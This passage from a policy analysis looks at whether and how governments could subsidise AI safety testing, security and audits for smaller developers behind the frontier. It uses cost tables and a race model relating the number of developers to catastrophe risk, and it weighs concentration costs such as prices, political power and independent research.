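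Companies that receive the money may also shape the rules. Officials will need advice on what counts as safety research, and the largest developers employ many of the people who can give it. A company could suggest that only research on models trained with more than 10^26 operations should qualify, arguing that those models are the most dangerous. Few models have passed that level, so the rule would exclude nearly every company behind the frontier. Nobody yet knows how common this would be, since no large safety subsidy exists.

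*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions against thresholds based on generic measures of company size and suggests using training compute, if at all, as a first filter. Officials running a subsidy could do the same, then examine the model's abilities and the company's finances. They could also publish companies' suggestions and work out who would gain from each one before adopting it.

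### Keeping a follower in the market

Suppose a follower has $500 million in revenue and a surplus of $20 million before safety costs. A new law requires it to spend $12 million on tests, $10 million on security and $8 million on audits and paperwork. The total is $30 million, so the follower would lose $10 million a year.

| Support | Value this year | Follower's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million loss |
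| Ordinary 40% tax credit | $0 | $10 million loss |
| Refundable 40% tax credit | $12 million | $2 million profit |
| Shared tests and audit tools | $13 million | $3 million profit |

The refundable credit keeps the company at the frontier, while the ordinary credit doesn't help it. Shared services also keep it there if they take over $9 million of testing and $4 million of audit work. These services might cost the public more at first, but other followers could use them too.

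A private company could sell some of the same help. Kennedy School Review proposes "Compliance-as-a-Service", in which a specialist translates legal terms into technical plans and spreads the cost of dealing with regulators over many start-ups. This would need little public money, though a dominant specialist could charge high prices.

None of this would be enough if the follower also had to find $3 billion for its next cluster. A government could offer cheap computing for training, but in the race model by Jensen and colleagues, helping the weaker developer can lead both developers to cut corners on safety.

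### Would more frontier developers be better?

In Gan's race model, adding developers makes a catastrophe more likely. The second column below shows how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger before a developer will accept the delay.

| Equal developers | Danger a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 53% |
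| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 95% | 81% |

Gan took the 75 percent as given, set the value of a head start so that three developers would put half their compute into capability research, and varied the number of developers. The risk is the same with four developers as with five because in both cases they put all their compute into capability research except a fixed 5 percent for safety.

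Much of the jump from two developers to three comes from how Gan divides the danger. Each developer contributes an equal share of a fixed total, so adding a third developer reduces each share from a half to a third and gives each developer less reason to slow down on account of its own model. When Gan instead gives every developer a fixed amount of danger, the figure in the second column barely changes (0.075 with two developers, 0.083 with three and 0.080 with four). The overall risk still rises with each added developer, up to the five Gan tested, because each one adds its own danger.

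The starting assumptions also matter. If the risk with three racing developers were 25 percent instead of 75, a common limit on research would reduce it by 21 percentage points instead of 69, so the number of racers would probably matter less too. If the dangerous period lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of a head start would make three developers settle on the assumed 50 percent.

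A subsidised follower would also differ from the developers in the table, which are all level and have equally large clusters. By Gan's formula, a follower has a 17 percent chance of winning the commercial prize if it is one year behind two level leaders, and an 8 percent chance if it is two years behind. Keeping such a company in business should put less pressure on the leaders than adding an equal rival, unless the subsidy helps it catch up.

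Subsidies for followers could be conditional on their limiting capability research. If one of the three developers in Gan's model almost stopped this research, the other two would cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. But that developer would give up most of its chance at the prize, so a small safety grant wouldn't persuade it.

Open publication could remove the reason to race. If every developer immediately published its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and in the theoretical model they would all slow to the pace set by a common limit, however many there were. Open-weight followers don't bring this about, because they usually release a model after training it, may keep their methods private, and can't make the leaders publish.

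Gan's model leaves out the costs of concentration. Prices would probably be higher with fewer sellers. As an example with invented figures, if customers spent $100 billion a year on AI models and the loss of one developer raised prices by 5 percent, they would pay $5 billion more, almost four times the middle subsidy budget described earlier.

Political power is harder to value in money. A government that depends on two companies for its cyber defences and disease research can't easily punish either of them. Two companies can also agree on what to ask of lawmakers more easily than six could, although a common limit would also be easier to negotiate.

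Independent research would suffer too. Outsiders can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. If the open-weight followers shut down, researchers would be left with older models that might not behave like new ones. Having fewer companies would also mean fewer approaches to safety, so the same mistake could spread more widely.

Lower prices alone can't justify adding another developer to the race if the danger is anywhere near Gan's figures. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, saving $5 billion would justify an added risk of at most about 1 in 680,000 that everyone in the United States dies. Going from two developers to three adds 22 percentage points of catastrophe risk in Gan's model. Even if that figure were a thousand times too high, the added risk would be about 1 in 4,500, though not every catastrophe in the model would kill everyone. A dominant developer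 might also threaten democratic government, which could change this comparison, but nobody has a good estimate of that risk.

A developer a year or two behind the frontier can still sell cheaper models and let outsiders study them, so lower prices and independent research don't require every follower to catch up. Governments can therefore help followers with tests, audits and published safety research, and leave them to raise the money for larger training runs themselves.
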